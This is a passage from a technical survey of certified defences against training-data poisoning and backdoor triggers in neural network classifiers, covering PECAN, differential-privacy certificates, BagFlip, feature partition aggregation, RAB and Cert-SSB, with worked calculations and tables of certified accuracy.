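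Part of the problem is that the proof counts a network as lost as soon as its data contain one poisoned example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tests a less pessimistic method, EnsembleCert, which takes into account how many changed labels each model can withstand. When the individual models were robust, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many. For the antivirus company, fewer parts would give each network more files to learn from. But the experiments used very wide networks, and EnsembleCert covers only attackers who change labels, so it doesn't yet help against files written from scratch or against triggers.

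An attacker may also only want PECAN to abstain. Zhang and colleagues warn about this and suggest a fallback system or a human reviewer for those cases. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrated backdoors aimed at the certifier and found that existing backdoor removal methods worked poorly against them. One of these methods, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons that are least active on average. After it deleted 75% of the neurons in an MNIST classifier, certified robustness on images with the trigger was still only 38.0%, compared with a target of 90.8%.

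That attack targeted a single classifier. In PECAN, each inserted file can remove the certificate from at most one network, so it lowers the radius by at most one. If the company in the example acts only on predictions with a radius of at least 300, an attacker needs at least 101 insertions to push this file below the threshold by poisoning alone.

The trigger gives the attacker an easier way to stop PECAN from certifying a prediction. The company has only the triggered file, so the certifier checks inputs within the trigger limit of that file, and some of these are up to twice the limit away from the original. Networks that the certifier would have certified on the original file may therefore fail on the triggered one. PECAN's certificate guarantees that the winning label won't change, but not that PECAN can certify it again after the attack.

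### A certificate from differential privacy

PECAN gives each network either a full certified vote or none. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, instead randomise the classifier and calculate how far an attacker could shift the probability of each label. They borrow the method from differential privacy, which was developed to stop a program's output from revealing too much about any one person's data. A randomised program is differentially private if a small change to its input barely changes the probabilities of its outputs, and this also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the input.

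Write M(X) for the random output of a program on input X, and X′ for an input that the attacker could substitute. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs B,

Pr[M(X) in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) in B] + δ

The number ε allows the probabilities to differ by a factor, and δ allows a further fixed amount. Increasing one lets the other be smaller, so a single program satisfies the condition for many pairs of ε and δ. Its privacy profile, δ(ε), gives the smallest δ that works for each ε. δ(0) is the easiest value to interpret, because it is the most the attacker can change the probability of any result. If δ(0) is 0.1, the attacker can't change any label's probability by more than ten percentage points.

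Here the input X is the training set together with the test input, and the output is a randomly chosen model together with a noisy copy of the test input. The classifier returns the label that this combination produces most often. Let p1 be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p2 an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Rearranging the definition gives the lowest probability that the winner could have after an attack, and the highest that the runner-up could have. The winner stays ahead if

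max over ε of [ e^(−ε) × ( p1 − δ(ε) ) ] + max over ε of [ e^(−ε) × ( 1 − p2 − δ(ε) ) ] > 1

When ε is zero in both terms, this reduces to p1 − p2 > 2 × δ(0). The lead must be more than twice the probability the attacker can move, because probability taken from the winner can go to the runner-up. Other values of ε often allow a smaller lead.

Privacy profiles let the defender analyse each source of randomness separately and then combine the results. For each random step, a computer calculates how much more likely each outcome is under one input than under the other. The logarithms of these ratios add up across steps, so the computer can calculate the profile of the whole process, even when training and testing use different kinds of randomness. Earlier methods either summarised each step more crudely, which weakened the guarantee, or were practical only when every step used the same simple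 kind of noise.

Deep partition aggregation doesn't need this numerical work. Saxena and colleagues treat it as a program that picks one of N parts at random and uses the model trained on that part. If the attacker has altered R parts, the chance of picking one of them is R/N. Otherwise the model is unaffected, and the attacker has only the trigger. With δ_b as the profile of the noise added to the test input, the combined profile is

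δ_c(ε) = R/N + ( 1 − R/N ) × δ_b(ε)

With 100 parts, ten changes to the training data, and a trigger whose l2 size is half the standard deviation of the noise, the noise alone gives δ_b(0) of about 0.20. δ_c(0) is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. The winning label needs a lead of 0.56 if we use only ε = 0, and 0.53 if we use the whole profile. The table extends the calculation to other trigger sizes, for a classifier with two labels.

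| Trigger size (l2) | δ_b(0) | δ_c(0) | Lead needed, using the whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Half the noise level | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Equal to the noise level | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Twice the noise level | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In the last row, ε = 0 alone would require a lead of more than 1, which is impossible. The whole profile still allows a certificate if the vote is almost unanimous. The defender can offset a larger trigger by adding more noise, but noise also hides details that the models need, which tends to shrink the lead.

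The formula counts a replaced training example as one change. A defender who uses the hash rule of deep partition aggregation should count it as two changes, as in PECAN, because the hash may assign the replacement to a different part from the original.

### Two kinds of training attacker

Saxena and colleagues consider two attackers. One can add or remove up to R training examples with any content. The other can alter up to R existing examples, but only by a limited l2 distance. Both can also add a trigger of limited l2 size.

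The defender can counter arbitrary examples with partitioning or DP-SGD, a standard method for training a single model with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of examples, limits the size of each example's gradient, and adds random noise to the total. The limit serves the same purpose as clipping in Abstract Gradient Training, and the noise helps hide the remaining effect of a poisoned example. The analysis handles each mix of additions and removals separately. This gives a stronger guarantee than one bound for all of them but requires checking R + 1 cases.

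Against an attacker who can only shift existing examples, the defender also adds noise to the training inputs. If the shift is small compared with this noise, the original and altered examples usually look alike once it is added, and the privacy profile shrinks in proportion. A shift of half the noise level cuts the bound to about a fifth of its value when the attacker can replace the same examples freely.

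The proof compares all the altered examples at once, so it needs their combined shift, calculated as in RAB. Ten examples that each move by 0.1 have a combined shift of about 0.32. Saxena and colleagues describe the limit in their experiments as applying to each example. If so, their certificates for this attacker overstate the protection whenever the attacker alters more than one example.

They tested the framework on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report certified accuracy only in graphs. For poisoning without a trigger, their analysis of DP-SGD certified more predictions than an earlier certificate based on differential privacy. They also found that the earlier work had wrongly assumed that changing many examples could shift the gradients no further than changing one. The guarantees for DP-SGD weaken as training goes on, because each step gives poisoned examples another chance to influence the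 model.

For joint attacks, one study compared partitioning with DP-SGD at several trigger sizes but didn't include PECAN. On CIFAR-10, it split the training set into 100 parts, so even a unanimous vote can withstand fewer than 50 changes, which is less than 0.1% of the training set. All the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the limit on poisoned examples doesn't cover that pretraining.

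Saxena and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, since certifying DP-SGD means training many models to estimate label probabilities. These estimates make the guarantees probabilistic, unlike PECAN's. Stronger guarantees can also reduce accuracy.

The trigger limits can also be very tight. In the MNIST test with shifted training examples, the trigger was limited to an l2 size of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, five times the limit. An attacker who altered all 784 pixels equally could change each by only about 0.007.

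## The view that the number of changed features should be limited

A limit on the number of changed features suits small, conspicuous triggers because it allows changes such as the single white pixel that an l2 limit of 0.2 rules out. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a special line of code in a program. Counting features also suits tables whose columns have different types or scales, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. The number of altered columns is still meaningful in such a table, whereas a distance that adds bytes of file size to numbers of registry keys has no obvious meaning.

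BagFlip's guarantee holds if the attacker changes only a limited number of features in each example. The guarantee of Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, feature partition aggregation, holds if the attacker changes only a limited number of features across the whole dataset, even if they change those features in every example.

### Small bags and random flips

Zhang and colleagues designed BagFlip to work with any learning algorithm, cover triggers as well as poisoned training data, and certify useful amounts of poisoning. It combines two earlier methods. Bagging certifies large radii but does not protect against a trigger that would fool a clean model. Defences that added random noise to both the training data and the test input did cover triggers, but their certificates were too small to be useful.

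The defender chooses a bag size, k, and a probability, ρ, of leaving a feature alone. Each vote then takes three steps:

1. Draw k training examples at random, as in bagging.
2. Go through every feature of the drawn examples and of the test input. Keep its value with probability ρ, and otherwise switch it to one of its other possible values at random.
3. Train a model on the noisy bag and use it to label the noisy test input.

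BagFlip's prediction is the label that this procedure produces most often. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 models.

Using a small bag makes the noise more effective. Noise protects a prediction by making the original and attacked data hard to tell apart, and each altered feature makes this more difficult. A small bag leaves out nearly all the poisoned examples, so the noise has few altered features to mask. The small bag also makes the certificate easier to compute. FeatFlip, an earlier defence that used noise without bags, would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory to prepare its certificates for the full MNIST dataset, and was tested on only 100 training examples.

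The certificate covers an attacker who alters up to s features in each of r training examples, and up to s features in the test input. In the main version, the attacker can't change labels. Another version allows label changes and counts each one as one more changed feature. Neither version covers an attacker who inserts or removes examples.

### Finding the worst case

Suppose the noisy models give the winning label with probability p before the attack. The defender needs a lower bound on this probability after any permitted attack.

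The proof relies on the fact that the original and attacked data can produce the same noisy sample, meaning a noisy bag together with a noisy test input. When they do, the learning algorithm produces the same model and the same label. An attack therefore can't change the label for any given sample, only how likely each sample is.

In the worst case, the samples that lead to a wrong label are the ones that the attack makes much more common. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, gives a way to calculate this worst case. It ranks the samples from highest to lowest likelihood ratio, which is a sample's probability before the attack divided by its probability after it. The most fragile classifier consistent with p gives the winning label to the samples at the top of the list until their original probabilities add up to p, and gives a wrong label to the rest.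 The lower bound is the sum of the probabilities after the attack of the samples with the winning label. With two labels, the prediction is certified if this bound is above one half.

The ratio has a simple form. Let γ be the probability that noise switches a feature to one particular other value. If each feature has K other values, γ = (1 − ρ)/K. Suppose a noisy sample differs from the original data in Δ features and from the attacked data in Δ′ features. Every difference contributes a factor of γ to the sample's probability and every match contributes a factor of ρ, so

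likelihood ratio = (γ/ρ)^(Δ − Δ′) = (γ/ρ)^t

where t = Δ − Δ′. Features that the attacker left alone add equally to Δ and Δ′, so they cancel. Among the altered features, t is the number that show the attacker's value in the noisy sample minus the number that show the original value. Since γ is smaller than ρ, samples that resemble the attacked data have a high t and a low ratio.

A computer can therefore sort samples into large groups using only t and the number of poisoned examples in the bag. All samples with the same t have the same ratio. On MNIST this exact calculation still took 85 hours. Zhang and colleagues cut it to two hours by leaving out bags with unusually many poisoned examples, which slightly lowers the bound but keeps it valid. The defender stores the results in a table, so certifying a prediction later requires only counting votes and looking up the radius.

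### A worked example with one, two and three features

The effect of the trigger limit is easiest to see when no training data is poisoned. If every pixel in an image is black or white, and the noise leaves each pixel unchanged with probability 0.9, then ρ is 0.9, γ is 0.1, and each altered pixel can change the likelihood ratio by a factor of nine.

Suppose the attacker turns one black pixel white. Before the attack, 10% of noisy copies show that pixel as white. Afterwards, 90% do. If every wrong vote came from a copy with the white pixel, the attack would make wrong votes nine times as common. The label is safe if

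9 × (1 − p) < 0.5

which requires p to be above 94.44%.

With two altered pixels, the noisy copies fall into three groups.

| Altered pixels in the noisy copy | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the original value | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |
| One shows each value | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Both show the attacker's value | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1/81 |

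The first two groups have a combined probability of 0.99 before the attack and 0.19 after it. To get above 0.5, the winning label needs another 0.31 from the last group. The attack makes that group 81 times as common, so the label needs 0.31/81 = 0.0038 from it before the attack. Therefore p must be above 0.99 + 0.0038 = 0.9938.

The same calculation for three pixels gives a factor of 9³ = 729. Wrong votes must then make up less than 0.5/729 = 0.07% of the total, so p must be above 99.93%. For up to six pixels, the requirement is

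p > 1 − 1 / (2 × 9^s)

and each additional pixel cuts the permitted share of wrong votes to a ninth.

The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of models. The chance that 1,000 models all agree is p^1000, which is 0.1% when p is 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931. If all 1,000 models agree, the defender can therefore be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.31%. That is enough for one altered pixel, but just short of the 99.38% needed for two.

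| Altered pixels (s) | Agreement needed | Unanimous models needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.44% | 121 |
| 2 | 99.38% | 1,116 |
| 3 | 99.93% | about 10,070 |

The defender could train more models, but the computation required grows about ninefold with each additional pixel. Training 1,000 models on MNIST already took Zhang and colleagues about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

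In practice the requirement is stricter. Zhang and colleagues use the same models for many test inputs, so they divide the permitted 0.1% chance of error among all the inputs and possible labels. With 10,000 MNIST images and ten labels, a unanimous vote by 1,000 models is proof of only 98.2% agreement. After the planned number of predictions, the defender must train a new set of models.

More noise allows the limit on changed pixels to be higher. If ρ is 0.8, the requirements for one, two and three pixels fall to 87.5%, 96.9% and 99.2%, so 1,000 unanimous models could cover three pixels. But the noise would then flip about 157 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit instead of 78, and the models would be less likely to agree. Even when only the training images were noisy, accuracy on MNIST fell from 94.5% with plain bagging to 93.6% at ρ = 0.9 and 90.7% at ρ = 0.8.

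### Adding the poisoned examples

Each time a bag includes a poisoned example, the noise has to hide up to s more altered features. If c of the k draws are poisoned, the bag and the test input together contain up to (c + 1) × s altered features.

Suppose the attacker changes one pixel in each of 60 images out of 60,000 and one pixel in the test image, and the defender uses bags of 100 images. About 90.5% of bags contain no poisoned image, and 9.1% contain one. At ρ = 0.9, the agreement needed rises only slightly, from 94.4% to 95.2%. If the attacker poisons 600 images instead, only 36.6% of bags contain no poisoned image, and the agreement needed rises to 99.6%. The defender can't establish that level with 1,000 models, even if they all agree.

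BagFlip uses the same limit, s, on the number of changed features in each training example and in the test input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the attacker can make different changes in the two places, the defender should allow the larger set of changes in both. If the attacker can rewrite whole training examples, s would then have to equal the total number of features, and the certificate would also have to allow any change to the test input, which is the impossible case (b). PECAN avoids this by limiting the trigger separately.

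The feature count also depends on how the defender represents the data. BagFlip needs each feature to have a fixed set of possible values, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists discrete features among the restrictions of earlier certificates for joint attacks. Zhang and colleagues reduced every MNIST and EMBER feature to two values, and every CIFAR-10 colour value to four. A faint pattern over a whole picture may therefore count as only a few changes, since most pixels keep the same value after this reduction, but an attack that moves 100 features to different values still counts as 100 changes.

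Using more categories preserves more detail but weakens the certificate. With four possible values and ρ = 0.9, noise switches a feature to each of the other values with probability 1/30. The attack can then make some samples 27 times as common instead of nine, and certifying against a single altered feature requires 98.1% agreement instead of 94.4%. This may partly explain why BagFlip could certify almost nothing on CIFAR-10, even against a one-feature trigger.

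### One compromised sensor

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed feature partition aggregation to defend against the attacker in case (d), who takes over one sensor in a network and falsifies its readings throughout the data.

Every training example is then poisoned, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that defences based on the number of poisoned examples typically cover poisoning rates below 1%. BagFlip has the same difficulty. A bag of 100 examples would contain 100 falsified readings and the test input would contain one more, so the noise would have to hide 101 altered features, although the attacker controls only one sensor. Earlier certificates based on the number of changed features don't help either, because they cover only evasion.

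Feature partition aggregation divides the features among T models so that no two models share a feature. Each model trains on every example but uses only its own features, both in training and at test time, and the models vote on the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the method as the transpose of deep partition aggregation, which divides the rows of the training table (the examples) among the models instead of the columns (the features).

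Only one model uses each sensor's readings, so an attacker who controls one sensor can affect only one model. The other T − 1 models have unaltered training data and see an unaltered part of the test input. Training is deterministic, so they give the same votes as they would without the attack. This holds whether the attacker falsifies one reading or three million, and whether they do so during training, at test time, or both.

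An attacker who alters r features can therefore change at most r votes. As in deep partition aggregation, the certified radius is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with one vote first subtracted from the lead if the winner would lose a tie. If 70 of 115 models vote "ship", 30 vote "plane" and the rest vote for other labels, the lead is 40. The radius is then 20 if "ship" wins ties and 19 if "plane" does.

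Here, though, a replacement can change only one vote, because a feature stays with the same model whatever values the attacker gives it. A rewritten example in deep partition aggregation can change two.

A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts once toward the limit. This suits backdoor attacks, which usually put the same trigger in both. Falsifying four sensors in the training data and three different ones in the test input counts as changing seven features.

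The proof depends on the number of affected models rather than the number of changed features, so it helps to give one model all the features an attacker could control together. Suppose one weather station supplies six readings. An attacker who takes over the station could change six votes if each reading goes to a different model, but only one vote if they all go to the same model. This works only if the defender knows which features an attacker is likely to control together.

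### How many features it certifies

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image datasets and two tabular ones. The tabular datasets are Weather, which has more than three million training examples and is used to predict temperature, and Ames, which is used to predict house sale prices. On both tabular datasets, each model predicts a number and the defence takes the median. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true price. To push the median outside this range, an attacker has to push more than half of the models' predictions past the same end of it, so the proof can treat the task as a vote between two labels.

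The median certificate below is the number of changed features that the defence can withstand for at least half of the test inputs, counting incorrect predictions as failures.

| Dataset | Features | Models (T) | Median certificate | Accuracy with the defence | Accuracy of one model using all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 95.4% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 99.6% |
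| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 88.1% |

A CIFAR-10 pixel here includes all three of its colour values, whereas BagFlip counts each colour value as a separate feature.

The image results come from a run-off instead of a simple vote. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for one of those two, so votes from models that first chose another label can widen the lead. The run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. It makes no difference for Weather and Ames, where the proof has only two labels.

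Hammoudeh and Lowd compare their results with randomized ablation, a defence against evasion that repeatedly hides all but a random selection of features and takes a vote. An improved version had median certificates of 10 pixels on both image datasets and one feature on both tables. It can require up to 100,000 evaluations for each prediction, while feature partition aggregation needs one per model. On CIFAR-10, a prediction took about seven milliseconds with feature partition aggregation and more than five seconds with ablation.

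They conclude that the added protection against poisoning comes "essentially for free". That is fair as a comparison with randomized ablation, which was 64.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 at its best median certificate. But the defence is 33 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an undefended model. Each of the 115 models receives only about nine pixels, and none can learn from combinations of pixels assigned to different models.

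Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a model learns more from nine pixels spread over the picture than from nine close together. Giving each model regularly spaced pixels instead of a random selection raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Regular spacing had no consistent advantage on tables, where the order of the columns doesn't indicate similarity. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried letting models share features, which worked slightly better than random selection, but on images regular spacing usually worked better still.

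### The ceiling at half the models

As with deep partition aggregation, the radius can't exceed half the number of models. With 115 models, the defence can certify predictions against changes to at most 57 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

Using more models raises this ceiling but gives each one fewer pixels. The table shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with the run-off.

| Models (T) | Pixels per model | Accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling | Certified accuracy at 13 pixels | At 52 pixels | At 130 pixels |
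|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 205 | 91.8% | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | about 41 | 78.6% | 8 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | about 9 | 62.4% | 13 | 57 | 50.0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 250 | about 4 | 53.5% | 5 | 125 | 45.5% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 500 | about 2 | 44.6% | None | 250 | 39.6% | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35.5% | None | 512 | 32.0% | 23.2% | 12.6% |

The last two rows have no median certificate because the defence labels fewer than half the images correctly.

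The finest possible division gives each pixel its own model. The defence can then certify predictions against at most 512 altered pixels, half the image, but its accuracy is only 35.5%. At 130 altered pixels, about an eighth of the image, certified accuracy is 12.6%. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare this with a program that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label. That program is right 10% of the time, barely worse than the defence, and no attack can change its answer. On Ames, the defence does no better than always guessing the median price once the attacker controls ten of the 352 features.

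An attacker can exceed the ceiling by changing a small part of an image. With regular spacing and 115 models, neighbouring pixels along a row go to different models, so changing 58 consecutive pixels, less than two full rows of a CIFAR-10 image, affects 58 models. No certificate can cover that many.

The proof counts altered features, regardless of how much each one changes. In case (c), every feature changes slightly, so every model receives an altered input and the proof has to treat every vote as controlled by the attacker. The models might all give the same labels as before, but counting altered features can't show this.

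### Rewritten rows and changed labels

Limiting the number of altered features also leaves the defence exposed to an attacker who rewrites whole training examples. A feature counts as altered if it changes in even one example, so completely rewriting a single CIFAR-10 image brings the count to 1,024, far above any possible radius. That one image is enough to defeat the certificate, although the certificate may still hold when 50,000 images are slightly altered.

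The main guarantee doesn't cover inserted examples, because it compares two training tables of the same size with the same labels. For the antivirus company, the method is therefore suitable if someone tampers with the tool that counts registry keys, but not if someone submits new files to the platforms, because each new file would reach every model.

A changed label would reach every model too, because all of them train on the full list of labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two extensions that limit each label to one model. One divides both the features and the examples among the models. The other lets every model use its features from all the examples but hides most of the labels from it. The radius in both covers the combined number of altered features and changed labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open which version would work better in practice.

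Both extensions need to assign examples to models using something the attacker can't alter, such as a fixed row number. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the assignment as a function of an example's features and label, but the attacker can change both. Falsifying one sensor could then move many examples to different models and change many votes, while the proof accounts for only one changed vote.

With fixed row numbers, dividing both rows and columns would give broader protection than Hammoudeh and Lowd set out to prove. Each rewritten row or altered column would affect only one model, so an attacker who rewrote five rows and controlled three sensors could change at most eight votes. But the models would have very little to learn from. On CIFAR-10, with 115 models, each would train on about 435 images and see about nine pixels per image.

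## The view that total distance should be limited instead of the number of features

A certificate that counts changed features gives no protection in case (c), where the attacker changes every feature slightly. Defences that limit total distance protect against changes to any number of features, provided the combined change is small. They therefore suit attacks that spread a faint pattern over a whole picture, which a person looking through the training data could easily miss.

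### How RAB works

RAB extends randomized smoothing, a defence against evasion that adds random noise to a test input many times and returns the most common label. Weber and colleagues apply the same idea to the training data, in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the training set. In each copy, add fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every example.
2. Train one model on each copy.
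3. Compute a hash of each trained model's file, and use it as the seed for a single noise vector. Add that vector to every test input that the model labels.
4. Let the models vote.

The third step improves accuracy, because models trained only on noisy examples do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80% at small distances. The noise vector is fixed once a model has been trained, so it counts as part of the model in the proof, and all the certified protection comes from the noise in the training data.

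### The combined distance

Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the attacker's changes to the features of the n training examples, with ‖δ‖ for the l2 size of a change. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a randomly trained model votes for the winning label, and pB an upper bound for the runner-up. RAB certifies the prediction if

√( ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² ) < (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

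The proof treats the whole training set as one long list of numbers. The attack shifts this list by a distance d, which is the left side of the formula. As in BagFlip, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst case, which here is that all the wrong votes come from the noisy datasets furthest in the direction of the shift. Noise in other directions makes no difference, so the problem reduces to one bell curve with standard deviation σ. With two labels, the attack can at worst lower the winner's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on that curve back into a probability. The winner's probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

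Weber and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. If a defender knows only pA and pB, any change larger than the bound would defeat some learning algorithm.

If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r examples, the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < ( σ / (2√r) ) × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

An attacker who poisons four times as many examples must therefore make the pattern half as large to stay within the certificate.

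As in the BagFlip example, 1,000 unanimous models give a pA of 99.31%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46. At σ = 0.2, which Weber and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.49 and covers a pattern of size 0.1 in up to 24 training images. At σ = 0.5, which they used for MNIST, the radius is 1.23 and covers the same pattern in up to 151 images.

RAB doesn't cover inserted or removed examples, because its proof compares two training sets of the same size. It doesn't cover changed labels either. In a dirty-label attack, the comparison dataset has clean features but keeps the attacker's false labels, so the certificate rules out an effect from the pattern but not from the false labels.

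The certificate also compares predictions for the same triggered input, so it doesn't limit the trigger. The general theorem behind RAB does allow the test input to change. If the defender also added fresh Gaussian noise to the test input, the trigger would add one more term to the sum of squares. The differential-privacy framework of Saxena and colleagues certifies against joint attacks, which change both the training data and the test input.

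### What an l2 limit allows in an image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If an attacker changes m of these values by the same amount c, the l2 distance is c × √m. The table applies this formula to an l2 limit of 0.75, with values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Values changed | Change to each | l2 distance | Within 0.75? |
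|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value in one pixel | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | At the limit |
| One black pixel turned white | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | No |
| Four pixels made slightly brighter | 12 | 0.2 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Very faint pattern over the whole image | 3,072 | 0.0135 | 0.75 | At the limit |
| Stronger pattern over the whole image | 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.22 | No |

Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a change of 0.0135 is about three and a half levels and a change of 0.04 is about ten. A faint blended pattern can therefore fall well outside the limit, while a large change to a single colour value falls within it.

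These figures are for one image. RAB's limit applies to all the poisoned images together, so each image can change less. If an attacker adds the same even pattern to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, a combined limit of 0.75 allows each value to change by 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a level.

Replacing a whole training image changes it by far more than any of these limits allow. If every value changes by 0.25, the distance is 13.9. A distance limit therefore gives almost no protection in case (a), which voting defences such as deep partition aggregation cover completely.

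### RAB against small and whole-image triggers

Weber and colleagues tested RAB with three triggers: one altered pixel, four altered pixels, and a fixed random pattern blended into the whole image. All three had an l2 size of 0.1. The table gives certified accuracy on triggered inputs that had fooled an undefended model, so the undefended model's accuracy on them is zero.

| Dataset | One pixel | Four pixels | Whole image | Accuracy on clean inputs: undefended | With RAB |
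|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.5% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 93% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 59–61% | 57% |
| ImageNette | 15.9% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 93–95% | 92% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shape of the trigger makes almost no difference. The theory predicts this because the certificate depends only on distance. The larger differences on ImageNette may arise because each trigger fooled the undefended model on a different set of images.

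RAB therefore covers whole-image triggers, but the one tested here was extremely faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l2 size of 0.1 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.0018 per value. That is less than half of one level in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the picture in that format would round much of the pattern away.

The training sets were also tiny. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, which is 60 and 50 images respectively. The certificate doesn't cover poisoning of the pretraining data.

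When predictions without a proof were also counted, RAB labelled about 40% of the triggered MNIST images correctly. Activation clustering, an uncertified defence that looks for unusual activity inside a trained network, labelled between 57% and 64% correctly. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better, with about 43% compared with at most 31% for activation clustering.

RAB did better on Spambase, a dataset of emails with 57 features each. Weber and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which let them calculate the effect of the noise exactly instead of training many models. With this classifier, RAB certified between 33% and 42% of the inputs that had fooled an undefended classifier. The same nearest-neighbour method certified less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise images.

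### Why smoothing weakens as inputs grow

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied how much protection noise can give when an input has d features. They considered a classifier that simply adds up all the features. If an attacker raises each feature by ε, the total rises by d × ε. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ × √d, because independent random errors partly cancel. Measured against the noise, the attack therefore has a strength of

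√d × ε / σ

With four times as many features, the attacker needs only half the change per feature to have the same effect.

The table shows what this means for smoothing a test input with σ = 0.5, when 1,000 noisy votes all agree.

| Input | Features | Certified l2 radius | Largest even change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1.23 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.23 | 0.022 |
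| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1.23 | 0.003 |

As the number of features d grows, the change that a fixed l2 radius permits to each feature shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Kumar and colleagues prove that noise drawn independently for each feature from the same symmetric, continuous distribution can't achieve a better rate, so it can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor. Noise drawn evenly from a fixed range does worse, with the permitted change per feature shrinking in proportion to 1/d.

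*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the l2 radius that contains the factor 1/√d, where d is the number of features. This is consistent with the claim above, because the bound also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows roughly in proportion to √d, so the two factors cancel. The l2 radius shrinks only if the defender reduces σ as d grows.

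A defender can restore the allowance per feature by increasing the noise level σ in proportion to √d, but the noise soon obscures values that range only from 0 to 1. Large photographs may tolerate more noise than small ones, because many neighbouring pixels show the same part of an object. The antivirus company can add less noise, because no neighbouring features repeat the information in a file's count of registry keys.

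In RAB, poisoning more examples reduces the permitted change to each number, just as altering more features does. A pattern spread evenly over d features in each of r examples alters r × d numbers, so the permitted change to each is the radius divided by √(r × d).

### Cert-SSB and noise for each example

RAB adds the same amount of noise to every example. In *Cert-SSB*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is inefficient because some examples lie much closer than others to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. An example near the boundary can tolerate little noise before the models mislabel it, while one further away could take more and gain a larger radius. Cert-SSB searches for the noise level that maximises each example's radius, then trains its models with those levels.

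When the noise differs between test inputs, two nearby inputs could receive different labels even though each one's certificate covers the other. To prevent this, Cert-SSB stores every input it has certified, with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside the region of an earlier one, it gets the earlier input's label. An input's label can therefore depend on which inputs came before it.

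Qiao and colleagues compared Cert-SSB with RAB on the same three kinds of trigger, using two measures of certified performance. For whole-image triggers on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, Cert-SSB scored 46.6% to RAB's 37.0% on the first measure and 24.7% to 20.8% on the second. At a radius of 1.0, Cert-SSB scored higher on the first measure, with 27.3% to RAB's 15.0%, but lower on the second, with 1.0% to 8.9%. Each figure is the method's best result at that radius across several noise levels, so a single noise level may not achieve all of them.

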